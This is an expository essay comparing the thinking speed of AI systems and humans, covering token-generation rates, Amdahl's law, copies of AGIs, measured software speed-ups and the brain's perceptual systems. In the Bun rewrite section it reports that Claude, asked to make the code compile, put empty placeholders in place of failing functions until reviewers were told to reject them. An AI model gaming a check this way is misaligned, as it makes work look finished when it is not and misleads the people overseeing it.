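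AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) reports the book's argument that even an AGI no smarter than a moderate human genius would outcompete humanity, partly because it would think much faster, work around the clock and copy itself.

Some readers called the calculation a serious error, and in late 2025 Max Harms asked online what was wrong with it. One critic answered that a spike must be equivalent to far more than 1,000 transistor operations, possibly billions. Harms replied that the total number of operations matters less here than the number that must happen in sequence. For example, a circuit that multiplies two sixteen-bit numbers contains about 20,000 transistors but may need only about eight clock cycles. Another critic withdrew his objection during the exchange.

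Another objection in that discussion overestimated the time needed to simulate a group of 7,000 neurons that all connect to one another. The critic calculated that an H100 would need a millisecond, or about a million clock cycles, per step, because he multiplied two 7,000 by 7,000 matrices. A step only requires multiplying one such matrix by a vector of 7,000 activity levels, which takes 7,000 times less arithmetic. Most of the time then goes into reading the matrix's 49 million weights. If each weight is 16 bits, an MI455X could read them all in about 4 microseconds at its rated bandwidth, some 2,400 times faster than a neural step of 10 milliseconds.

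A speed-up in the thousands is plausible for a small network on an existing chip. That speed-up doesn't extend to a brain-sized network, which 290 of the same chips could run only 54 times a second. The transistors that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind exist, but nobody has built a machine that gives every neuron its own circuit.

### Erdil's objection

Ege Erdil, one of the prizewinners in the review of Cannell's energy claims, had earlier criticized the comparison of clock rates, in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024). His example was the A100, an NVIDIA GPU that runs at 1.41 billion cycles per second. Reading from the chip's nearest memory takes about 30 cycles, and reading from the next level takes 200 to 350. With other delays added, any matrix multiplication takes at least 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 cycles. One large enough to keep the arithmetic circuits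 near their rated speed takes about 100 microseconds.

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer works on the output of the one below. Erdil assumed about 100 layers with two matrix multiplications each, all of which have to happen in order:

100 microseconds × 200 = 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens per second

The chip can work on many conversations during those 20 milliseconds, but a single reply grows by only 50 tokens a second, because each token depends on the ones before it. Serial speed is the rate for one reply, and throughput is the total rate across all conversations. Erdil concluded that people should compare minds by throughput. He assumed that the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about the same as an H100, and that one pass through a leading model of the time takes 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP. The brain would then have enough computing power to produce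 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second, so he saw no meaningful sense in which the models thought faster than people.

His last step is weaker than the rest. A brain may have enough computing power for thousands of tokens a second, but a person still speaks about three words a second, and someone who wants an answer quickly cares about the speaking rate.

The figure of 50 tokens per second is not a physical limit either. If every multiplication took the minimum of 4.5 microseconds, 200 of them would take 0.9 milliseconds, which allows about 1,100 tokens per second. The longer time of 100 microseconds comes from keeping expensive circuits busy. Similarly, a commenter on Erdil's post who works on AI accelerators wrote that builders can make much faster machines but earn more from slower ones that many users share.

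### Token speeds in 2026

Erdil's figure still describes ordinary service quite well. OpenAI sells a fast version of its model GPT-5.6 Sol that writes up to 750 tokens per second. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes this as up to 14 times the standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens per second. Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* lists a median of 84 tokens per second on live traffic for a faster version of OpenAI's flagship.

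Faster systems exceeded that figure within months. In August 2024 the chipmaker Cerebras was running Llama 3.1 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, at 450 tokens per second. Cerebras makes a single chip that is 57 times the size of an H100 and holds 44 gigabytes of memory next to its circuits (Willison, *28th August 2024*, 2024). By May 2026 the company was running Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion weights, at 981 tokens per second, a speed that the testing firm Artificial Analysis verified. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) reports that this was 23 times the median, which implies a median of about 43 tokens per second.

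Such speeds are also possible without special chips. In June 2026, Xiaomi and its partner TileRT ran another trillion-weight model at more than 1,000 tokens per second on what Gizchina's *Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5-Pro Just Hit 1,000 Tokens Per Second!* (2026) describes as a standard server with eight GPUs. That is close to the speed that Erdil's minimum of 4.5 microseconds would allow, though on different hardware.

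The fastest large system in these reports is Amazon's Trainium3SR, which opened to a few customers on 1 December 2026. One type of chip reads the prompt, and another, with all its memory on the chip, writes the reply. Amazon says its coding model Ergo writes a little over 400 tokens per second on the older chip alone and up to 2,200 on the pair, and attributes the gain to faster access to the weights (Computertrends, *Amazon představil Trainium3SR*). Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* (2026) gives the whole system's bandwidth as 41 petabytes per second, nearly 1,800 times that of one MI455X.

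Taalas, a Canadian start-up, builds the weights of one model into the chip's wiring. The company measured its first chip running Llama 3.1 8B at more than 17,000 tokens per second for a single user. Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, written by a contractor for Taalas, gives about 2,000 tokens per second for the same model on Cerebras and 600 on Groq. The contractor also reports that storing the weights in only three to six bits clearly made the model worse.

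Higher clock rates contributed little to these gains. The MI455X's clock is less than twice as fast as the A100's, while the fastest services now generate text 20 to 40 times faster than Erdil calculated. Designers achieved this by shortening the path to the weights and letting arithmetic circuits sit idle. Some services also use a small model to predict several tokens ahead, which the large model then checks in one pass.

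Fast output is still expensive. The fast version of GPT-6 Astra writes up to 300 tokens per second, less than half the top speed of the weaker Sol, and IT之家's *最高每秒 300 个词元* (2026) gives its price as $300 per million tokens written. An hour of continuous writing at that speed would cost $324. Erdil argued that better answers take more time per token, noting that GPT-4 was slower than GPT-3.5. OpenAI's 2026 models fit this pattern, though their fast versions may run on different hardware.

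### How much faster dedicated hardware could be

The accelerator engineer who replied to Erdil also estimated how much silicon a machine built purely for speed would need. It would have a separate multiplier for every weight, much as the brain has a separate synapse for each. An H100 does the work of about 564,000 multipliers running once per clock cycle, so a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, would need 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100. The engineer assumed the brain runs at about 1,000 steps a second and thought such a machine could be about a million times faster.

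Erdil objected that signals take time to cross a machine of that kind. With 10¹⁵ multipliers, roughly one for each synapse in a brain, the silicon would cover around 2 square kilometres. Light takes 3.3 microseconds to travel one kilometre, so the whole machine could complete at most 300,000 steps a second, only 300 times the engineer's figure for the brain. The engineer answered that signals don't have to cross the whole machine at every step. Each layer would have its own cluster of chips and pass its results to the next cluster through optical links.

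This removes most of the delay. Suppose the 2 square kilometres consist of 100 layers, each a square about 140 metres wide. A signal in optical fibre crosses one layer in 0.7 microseconds and all hundred in 70 microseconds. A brain that takes 10 milliseconds per step needs one second for a hundred steps, so the machine would be about 14,000 times faster if its circuits added no delay of their own. This is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's figure of 10,000. But the machine would contain as much silicon as nearly two billion H100s, far more than anyone could buy. A smaller model would need far less silicon and have less delay.

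Another commenter estimated that a modern processor releases about 1,000 watts of heat per cubic centimetre and the brain about 0.01. Engineers have usually used higher power density to reach higher clock speeds, so he expected machines to run the brain's computation orders of magnitude faster than the brain does, once someone knew what that computation was.

However, more power does not by itself increase serial speed. The 290 accelerators needed for a brain-sized network use far more power than a brain but run more slowly, because they have to fetch their weights from memory. The argument from heat is good evidence that thinking can be faster than it is in biological brains, but engineers can achieve that speed only if they also solve the memory problem.

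### How fast people see, speak and read

People recognise things very quickly, given how slow neurons are. In 1996 Simon Thorpe and his colleagues showed volunteers photographs for 20 milliseconds each and asked them to react if a photograph contained an animal. After about 150 milliseconds, the electrical activity on the volunteers' scalps already differed between pictures with and without animals. At Cannell's estimate of 10 milliseconds per neural step, the brain had time for about fifteen steps.

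In 1982, Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard calculated that the brain can take only about a hundred steps in sequence during a complicated task, because a neuron needs a few milliseconds to respond and people do complicated things in a few hundred milliseconds. The AI programs of the time took millions of steps.

People are much slower. A speaker usually produces 200 words a minute, or 3.3 per second, and adults read silently at perhaps 240, or 4 per second. Erdil assumed one word per second for a fast typist and about 20 for a model that writes 50 tokens a second. On these numbers, the model writes five times as fast as most people read, though Erdil described it as not far from human reading speed. At nearly one word per token, it would write almost ten times as fast as they read.

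*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates the information throughput of human behaviour at about 10 bits per second, though the senses take in at least a billion. For example, someone who types 120 words a minute produces about ten letters a second, and each letter carries only about one bit of new information because English is predictable. If a token is about four letters long, a model generating 50 tokens per second produces 200 bits per second by the same count, and one generating 750 tokens per second produces 3,000.

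The estimate of 10 bits per second has been criticized because it counts deliberate choices, such as which key to press, and leaves out most of what the brain does to carry them out. Keeping a body upright or steering a finger to a key takes fast, continuous, unconscious corrections. A low output rate also does not prove that thinking is equally slow, since a chess player may consider many positions before making one move. The estimate is a reasonable measure of how fast a person can give instructions to a computer, but it poorly reflects how much happens in the brain meanwhile.

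### Layers and neural steps

Comparing the steps of a model with the steps of a brain is fairer than comparing clock cycles with spikes. If a neural step takes 10 milliseconds, the brain completes about 100 in a row each second. At Erdil's speed of 50 tokens per second, a model with 100 layers completes 100 × 50 = 5,000 layers in a row each second. The table applies the same calculation to the faster systems. Companies rarely publish the number of layers in their strongest models, so the table assumes 100 for all except Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32. It also assumes one pass per token.

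| System | Tokens per second | Layers per second | Speed relative to the brain if a layer equals a neural step | Speed relative to the brain if a full pass equals a neural step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil's estimate (2024) | 50 | 5,000 | 50 | 0.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, fast version | 300 | 30,000 | 300 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, fast version | 750 | 75,000 | 750 | 7.5 |
| Ergo on Trainium3SR | 2,200 | 220,000 | 2,200 | 22 |
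| Llama 3.1 8B on the Taalas chip | 17,000 | 540,000 | 5,400 | 170 |

The last two columns differ so much because they count different things as one step, and it is unclear which count is right. Counting layers makes sense for measuring how long a chain of dependent operations can be. But a layer uses only about a hundredth of the model's weights, while all the neurons in a brain can update during the same 10 milliseconds. Counting whole passes accounts for this difference, and by that measure Erdil's model runs at half the brain's speed.

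A layer also does different work from a neural step. It multiplies thousands of numbers precisely and reads a stored record of every earlier token in the conversation, whereas a neuron adds up noisy spikes. The brain carries its activity over from one step to the next, but a language model starts again at the first layer for each token, using only the text so far and its stored record of that text.

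Reasoning models write so much before they answer because a single pass has a fixed number of layers. A problem that takes more steps than that can't be finished in one pass, so the model has to write down an intermediate result and continue from it, as a person does with pencil and paper. Chung and colleagues measured 7,000 tokens for a graduate-level science question, which amounts to 700,000 successive layers in a model with 100 layers.

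Suppose a person needs ten minutes to answer the same question. The person's brain completes 60,000 neural steps in that time, and the model needs nearly twelve times as many steps, counting each layer as one. At 50 tokens per second, the model completes steps fifty times faster than the brain but answers only about four times faster, in 140 seconds. At 750 tokens per second, it answers in about 9 seconds, 64 times faster than the person. A model that needed ten times as many tokens would take longer than the person at the lower speed.

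Several participants in the discussion of Erdil's post concluded that comparing the thinking speed of people and machines is meaningful only for tasks that both can do. One of them judged that language models were already 10 to 100 times faster than people at such tasks. Another saw little sense in comparing current models with people, because a model could not yet found and run a company. But this participant expected future AI to do all of a founder's thinking at least 10 to 100 times faster than a human.

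Erdil's counterexample was computer chess. Around 1997, chess programs on ordinary PCs needed far more time than the best humans to play at their level, and it took a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to match Garry Kasparov at normal speed. A machine can therefore reach human quality before it reaches human speed. Another commenter doubted the example because extra time had helped strong human players more than it helped the programs of that era, but agreed that a machine given enough time could in principle have beaten a human playing under normal time limits. An early AGI that relied on very long chains of reasoning might likewise match human quality but work more slowly than humans until algorithms or chips improved.

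### Whether long chains of steps are useful

This leaves open whether good thinking takes many steps. Cannell thinks brains already solve problems in close to the fewest possible steps. An animal that reacts late may get eaten, so evolution favoured circuits with as few stages as possible. He also thinks long serial procedures make poor use of hardware. A conventional processor with tens of billions of transistors has a few dozen cores. A GPU with the same number of transistors has tens of thousands of arithmetic units, and its clock rate is not much lower. Because fetching data at every step also takes energy, he expects an efficient mind to do many operations in parallel and few in sequence.

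Byrnes replied that evolution could select only procedures that slow neurons can carry out. No animal could have used a way of recognising images that took a thousand steps in a row, even if it needed far fewer operations in total, because the answer would come too late. The absence of such procedures in brains is therefore no evidence that they don't exist. He found it plausible that image recognition gains little from extra sequential steps, but was less sure about reasoning and planning.

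He illustrated the trade-off with the sine function. A programmer who must deliver sin(x) within two clock cycles has to store a giant table of precomputed answers. With ten cycles, the programmer can first reduce x to a smaller range and use a smaller table. With 200 cycles, the programmer can use a short formula that needs hardly any memory. If the brain always has too few steps available, some of its trillions of synapses may serve as such tables. A machine could then do the same job with a smaller network, perhaps with a small, fast serial processor beside a large parallel one.

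Cannell's argument about energy is strong for perception, which both a brain and a good artificial network finish in a modest number of stages. It is weaker for problems that people solve slowly. The limit of a hundred steps applies only to what happens within a second, and a mathematician who works on a proof for a month goes through tens of millions of neural steps in series. Reasoning models also do better on hard questions when they can write thousands of tokens, which suggests that extra steps help even systems with very wide layers.

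Byrnes's stronger suggestion, that fast serial steps would help inside a single thought, has less evidence. People find computers useful for this kind of work, but they have to type each request at around 10 bits per second. A machine could call a serial program thousands of times while working on one problem. Nobody has yet shown how much this would improve ordinary judgement, as opposed to arithmetic, search and other tasks for which programmers already know a good serial procedure.

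## From faster thinking to faster results

A machine that thinks a thousand times faster than a person would not finish projects a thousand times faster, because most projects also involve waiting for cells to grow, for a factory to deliver a part or for someone to approve a plan. The time saved depends on how much of the project's time would otherwise be spent thinking.

### Amdahl's law

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl worked out the arithmetic in 1967, for programs that run on many processors when only part of the work can be divided among them. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, gives his formula, which applies to any process that speeds up only in part. If a fraction p of the time goes to the part that speeds up, and that part becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

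1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

If 90 days of a 100-day project are spent thinking, a mind that is 1,000 times faster cuts those 90 days to 0.09 days, or about two hours. The other 10 days remain, so the project takes 10.09 days and is about 10 times faster. If thinking took up 99 of the 100 days, the project would take 1.099 days and be about 91 times faster.

| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Upper limit |
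|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 1,000 |

When thinking takes up 90% of a project's time, a mind 1,000 times faster than a person finishes the project less than twice as fast as a mind 10 times faster than a person. For such work, the dispute over whether machines could think fifty or ten thousand times faster than people has little practical importance.

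The formula assumes that the project stays the same. John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on larger problems, and that the extra work is mainly work that can be divided among the processors. Similarly, a fast thinker could put far more thought into each step and so need fewer slow steps.

### What stays slow

Suppose a biologist is looking for a drug that stops a type of cell from growing. Each round takes four weeks: two for planning and analysis, and two for the cells to grow. Six rounds take 24 weeks. If the planning and analysis took almost no time, the six rounds would still take about 12 weeks, so the search would be only twice as fast. Growing a hundred dishes at once gives more results per round, but the first results still take two weeks.

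Better planning could save more time than faster planning. If the biologist's AI learned enough from each round to need two rounds instead of six, the search would take 4 weeks, one-sixth as long as before. Thought can replace more experiments in some fields than in others. A chemist can calculate some properties of a molecule without making it, but nobody can yet calculate reliably how a new drug will affect a patient over five years.

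Machinery causes similar delays. Sotala describes a scenario called a speed explosion, in which digital researchers design faster computers, move onto them and design the next generation in less time. The cycle keeps getting shorter until it reaches a limit, such as the time needed to build the computers.

Computing runs also take time, and an AI can't shorten them just by thinking faster. *Counting AGIs*, an analysis of how many AGIs the first developer could run, puts the usual length of a large training run at about 100 days. If AI researchers spent half their time waiting for such runs, doing everything else ten times faster would make their work only 1.8 times faster overall. They could respond by running many small experiments instead of a few large ones, or by making the runs more efficient. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its models had made a piece of AI training code run 3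 to 52 times faster, depending on the model. Those figures measure the code's speed, not how quickly the models did the work.

### Copying, pooling and editing

Machines have several advantages over people that don't require fast thinking, and the simplest is that they can be copied. A person needs two to three decades of growth and education before doing productive work, and Sotala cites an estimate that raising a child to 18 in the United States costs $216,000 to $252,000. The owner of a trained model can have another worker as soon as the weights are on another set of chips.

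Copies of a digital model can also pool what they learn. Because their weights are identical, each copy can learn from different data, and averaging the changes to the weights gives every copy some of what all the others learned. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, contrasts this with how people share knowledge. The weights in a brain work only in that brain, because no two brains have the same wiring, so people have to pass on knowledge through speech, writing and demonstration. Their output is only about 10 bits per second, by the estimate given earlier.

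During training, developers already have thousands of chips process different data and combine the resulting weight changes. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* points out that a fine-tune (extra training on a finished model) can also be shared with every copy. Copies that regularly merged their changes into one shared set of weights could keep learning and still keep most of the savings from batching. But the merged model has to retain what each copy learned, which is harder when the copies have been doing very different jobs.

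Engineers can add memory and processors to a machine, while a brain has to fit inside a skull. Sotala suggests that extra parallel hardware might act like a larger working memory, letting a mind consider more things at once even if it did not think faster. He notes that brain size correlates with intelligence among humans, among rats and across species. This correlation is weak evidence about machines, since larger brains may differ in other ways too.

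Developers can also edit a digital mind. They can make thousands of copies, change each one slightly, test them and keep the best. They can improve its algorithms as well, and the gains can be very large. Sotala cites a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms about 43,000. Editing a mind may be much harder than improving a planning algorithm, because the mind's abilities may depend on interactions among many parts that nobody understands. Sotala treats the ease of modifying minds and the speed of hardware progress as the two main uncertainties about these advantages.

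### How many workers a stock of chips could run

The chips that trained an AGI could afterwards run a great many copies of it. Karnofsky estimated the number in 2022, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He assumed that training takes 10³⁰ FLOP and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s:

10³⁰ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP/s = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

The computation used for training could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. The number falls to 30 million at Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per copy, and to 300,000 at 10¹⁷, the top of his mechanistic range. It is also proportional to the size of the training run, and Karnofsky's estimate is for an AGI built around 2036. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly what *Counting AGIs* projects for the largest run of 2026, would give 300,000 copies even at his low figure for computation per copy.

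*Counting AGIs* divides the computing power of the cluster that trained the AGI by what one AGI needs. It estimates that need in several ways, which give very different results for 2030.

| Assumption about running costs | Number of AGIs in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Cost per token grows in proportion to training computation | 8,000 to 90,000 |
| Each AGI needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 22 million |
| The model is 100 times the size of GPT-4 and runs on 102 million H100 equivalents | 20 to 225 million |
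| Cost per token stays at GPT-4's level | 6 billion |

*Counting AGIs* calls the first assumption the least justified. The first and third rows give ranges because guesses at how many tokens per second match one person's work run from 1.2, based on typing speed, to 13, a deliberately generous allowance for thinking, speaking and writing. All the rows that count tokens also assume that a machine's token is worth as much as a person's. If the machine needs 100 tokens to do what a person does with one, the number of human-equivalents falls by a factor of 100.

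A commenter objected to counting only the chips used for training. They argued that a company whose AGI could do any remote job would earn more from rented chips than anyone else, so it would outbid other customers until AGIs were running on most of the world's computers. *Counting AGIs* predicts that rival firms or national security rules would keep the company from getting most of those chips.

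Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* makes a similar estimate for a company's existing chips. It assumes that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100s for running models around September 2025, and that these produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, which gives

19 × 10¹² ÷ 240,000 ≈ 80 million workers

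But on software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens. A working day of such tasks takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, so the same token output corresponds to only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI estimates 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million.

Dividing the same chips' computation by 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain gives only about 100,000 workers, some 70 times fewer. Epoch AI calls the gap 500-fold, which does not match its own figures. The token method is the better guide to what existing models can do, because it is based on their measured resource use. But it applies only to tasks the models can complete, and Epoch AI stresses that OpenAI could not replace 7 million employees.

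### A thousand copies and one fast mind

Figures like these often combine the number of copies with their speed. A forecast discussed in *How much is 1.8 million years of work* gives the two separately, predicting that a model in 2030 will think 5 times as fast as a person and that its developer will be able to run at least a million copies. In a year, a million copies would do 5 million years of work, but no single line of thought would advance by more than a person could take it in 5 years.

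A thousand copies of a mind running at human speed can do as much work in a day as one mind running a thousand times faster, as long as the work can be divided. But suppose a proof takes a mathematician 30 days because each step depends on the one before. The fast mind finishes it in 43 minutes. A thousand copies can try a thousand approaches, and one may find a shortcut, but following the original route still takes 30 days. The fast mind could also do a thousand separate jobs one after another in the time the copies need to do them in parallel. One fast mind is therefore more flexible than many slower copies, although present chips can run the copies much more cheaply.

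Amdahl's law applies to copies too. If 90% of a project can be divided among a thousand workers, the project becomes about 10 times faster, or somewhat less in practice because the workers have to coordinate. Sotala observes that human organisations gain parallel speed but not serial speed when they add people, and that they become less efficient as they grow. Copies of an AI may coordinate better, since they could share goals and would not need to compete for promotion. But they may also share blind spots, which would make them less useful for checking one another's work.

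### Measured speed-ups in software

Most of the current evidence comes from software, where one of the largest reported speed-ups was in rewriting Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and at least two others checked the work of each copy that wrote code. The new version passed all of Bun's tests after 11 days and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

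He estimates that the rewrite was about 33 times faster in calendar time, but no human team did the same job for comparison. He created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought it in 2025. The task also suited AI unusually well because the old program showed exactly what the new one should do, about a million automatic checks could detect errors, and the work divided neatly into 1,448 files.

The bottleneck quickly moved from writing code to making it work. The log of changes records more than 750,000 new lines in the first nine hours, none of which worked yet. Nearly all the remaining time went into making the code compile, running tests and fixing failures. Some tests took more than a minute, a slow disk froze work for minutes at a time, and the machine crashed several times. At first, the copies also disrupted one another by undoing or hiding changes in their shared files. Sumner had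 to forbid the commands responsible and divide the copies among four separate working folders.

The copies wrote 690 million tokens in total:

690 million ÷ (11 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 730 tokens per second

That is slightly less than OpenAI's fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol can write in a single reply. If all 64 copies had run throughout, each would have averaged about 11 tokens per second, compared with the usual speed of around 50. They must have spent much of the time reading, waiting or not running at all, so faster token generation alone would not have shortened the project proportionally.

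The Rust version still had to reach users after it passed the tests. Anthropic first shipped it inside its coding tool Claude Code on 17 June, 34 days after Sumner merged it, and Willison (2026) found it there when he inspected the program in July. Bun's own release was still in a trial version on 8 July. Sumner lists 19 known errors that the rewrite introduced, all since fixed. If a human rewrite had taken a year and then the same 34 days to reach users, AI would have made the whole process only about 9 times faster, compared with 33 times for the rewrite alone.

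Ordinary development shows much smaller gains. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Output was measured by the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally checks before they take effect. Using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, the study compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months.

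Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. After allowing for changes that affected the whole company, He and colleagues attribute a factor of 1.46 to AI. The company did not assign the AI tools at random, so the size of the effect remains uncertain. Two stricter methods gave average gains of 14 to 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods understate the effect because it grows with use.

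By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. If AI had made writing code instantaneous and changed nothing else, a speed-up of 1.46 would imply that writing it had taken about a third of developers' time, since 1 − 1/1.46 = 0.32. More likely, AI sped up a larger part of the work by a smaller factor.

Reviewing became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Humans reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, while AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but this measure would miss slower damage, such as code that is harder to maintain.

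*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed and interviewed developers and found no evidence that using AI for code reviews removes the difficulty of handling so many changes. The survey can't establish causation, and the interviews suggest that developers may turn to AI reviews because they already have too much to check.

Writing more code also doesn't produce proportionally more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, without a matching rise in downloads. Older experiments cited by He and colleagues found that AI helped developers finish isolated tasks 21 to 56% faster, while one study found that experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with it. The largest gains have come where a computer can check the result, as with Bun, and gains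 shrink as more of the work depends on people.

### Working speed and task length

An AI's speed is also different from the length of the tasks it can complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures task length with a "time horizon". A model has a time horizon of one hour if it succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The model itself may need two minutes or five hours to do the same tasks.

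By Epoch AI's figures, GPT-5 takes 33 minutes to 5.6 hours to write 100,000 to 1 million tokens at 50 tokens per second, so it could be faster or much slower than a person on such a task. At 750 tokens per second, it would take 2 to 22 minutes. Faster chips would not make the model more likely to succeed unless it used the time saved to check its work or try again.

However, the rewrite of Bun needed human supervision, so it doesn't prove that an AI can complete a year-long task by itself. Sumner broke the project into small jobs, spent most of the 11 days monitoring them, and changed the instructions when something went wrong. When he asked for all the code to compile, Claude put empty placeholders in place of functions that had errors. He told the reviewing copies of Claude to reject such workarounds, and the workarounds stopped within a few hours.

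## The brain's specialised systems for perception

People write code slowly and with effort, but they recognise a friend's face or catch a ball without noticing the difficulty. The brain has large areas of tissue that do little besides these perceptual tasks. If people also depend on those areas when they reason, a machine without an equivalent could be slow or clumsy at much human work. But a machine might have comparable systems for subjects that people can only work through step by step, such as computer code.

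### From the retina to the face area

The retina contains about 100 million rods, which work in dim light, and 5 million cones, which detect colour. Only about a million axons lead from the eye to the brain (Yudkowsky, 2002, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*), so the retina has to condense what it receives by a factor of about a hundred. It does so partly by comparing each small patch of the image with its surroundings, so an evenly lit wall produces almost no signal, while the edge of a door produces a strong one. Some of the retina's output cells respond to movement in one direction, others to slowly moving edges or to uniform areas.

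The signals pass through a relay deep in the brain to the primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the head. V1 extracts edge orientation, motion, colour and depth. Artificial networks trained on natural images usually develop similar edge detectors in their first layers. Cannell writes in *Brain Efficiency* that these detectors appear so regularly that their absence often indicates a mistake in training. Partly for this reason, he considers V1 highly efficient at its job.

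Beyond V1, visual processing divides into two routes, one leading up to the parietal lobe for processing where things are and the other down to the temporal lobe for processing what they are. Areas further along the lower route respond to more complicated shapes, and their responses depend less on where in the image a shape appears. The whole sequence is fast enough for the brain to tell whether a picture contains an animal in about 150 milliseconds.

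Some areas on the lower route respond mainly to one kind of object. In 1997 Nancy Kanwisher, Josh McDermott and Marvin Chun scanned fifteen people looking at photographs. In twelve of them, a patch on the underside of the right temporal lobe was more active for faces than for everyday objects. The researchers then checked whether something other than faces could explain the difference, and found that the patch also responded more to faces than to scrambled faces, houses or human hands.

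A scan shows only that an area is active, but other evidence suggests that people need this area to see faces. Damage in the region can leave someone able to recognise objects but not faces. In 2012 Josef Parvizi, Kanwisher and others reported on a patient who had electrodes in the area for medical reasons. When the doctors switched on the current, the face of the man in front of the patient seemed to change into someone else's, while the rest of the room looked normal. Researchers dispute whether people are born with such an area or acquire it through experience.

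Vision takes up much of the brain. Yudkowsky cites an estimate that about half of the neocortex in non-human primates does only visual processing. David Van Essen, one of the neuroscientists behind that estimate, estimated that about 27% of human cortex is mainly visual. Researchers have distinguished more than thirty visual areas in the macaque.

All this tissue works in parallel, without conscious attention. It also saves computation by exploiting regularities in what animals see. For example, the centre of the visual field gets far more neurons than the edges, and the eyes move to point the centre at whatever matters. Yudkowsky cites a calculation that a visual cortex with maximum resolution everywhere would need 10,000 times as many cells. The uneven resolution makes the algorithm more complicated, because the same object produces a completely different pattern of activity when it moves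 away from the centre.

Colour vision also shows how closely these systems fit their environment. A survey of 622 samples of daylight found that natural light varies in only three main ways: in brightness, between sun and shade, and in redness as the sun gets lower. People have three kinds of cones, which is exactly enough to correct for these changes, so a leaf looks the same green at noon and at sunset. Natural surfaces vary in five to seven ways, which is more than three kinds of cones can capture, so some surfaces that differ physically look identical to us.

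A system tuned this closely does poorly on inputs it isn't tuned for. For example, two screens of random black and white dots may differ at half their positions, yet people see the same grey noise on both.

### Moravec's paradox

In the early 1970s, AI laboratories connected cameras and robot arms to their computers. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, recalls that the results were a shock. Programs that proved theorems or solved calculus problems did about as well as first-year college students, but the best robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. The observation that tasks people find hard can be easy for machines, and vice versa, became known as Moravec's paradox.

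His explanation begins with evolution. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain have become well organised for both. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old. People underrate their ability to see because everyone can do it, and they overrate their reasoning because until recently nothing else could compete with them at it.

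Arithmetic is the clearest case. In 1873 William Shanks published 707 digits of pi after years of calculation, but only the first 527 were correct. In 1989 a computer calculated more than a billion. Moravec judged that the average computer of the time was a million times better than people at arithmetic, about equal to them in narrow fields such as chess, and a million times worse at perception and movement.

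Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, explains the same difference in terms of hardware. A computer does arithmetic with about as few switching operations as possible. A person doing sums makes billions of neurons that evolved for seeing and moving imitate a calculator, and gets through about one digit a second. Moravec imagines rewiring the brain as 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each of which does 100 calculations a second:

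10¹⁰ × 100 = 10¹² calculations per second

The computers that AI researchers used for decades ran about a million instructions per second, so the rewired brain would have been a million times faster. They seemed powerful because people compared them with brains at a task for which brains are badly wired. They performed very poorly at vision, for which brains are well wired. A single image filled their memory, and analysing it seriously took hours. Around 1980, a robot cart at Stanford took five hours to get through a 30-metre obstacle course.

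Chess falls between arithmetic and vision in how efficiently the brain does it. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec noted that chess machines reached world-champion level with about a thirtieth of the processing power he estimated for a human brain from his work on the retina. He thought Kasparov might plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, but that hardly anyone else could.

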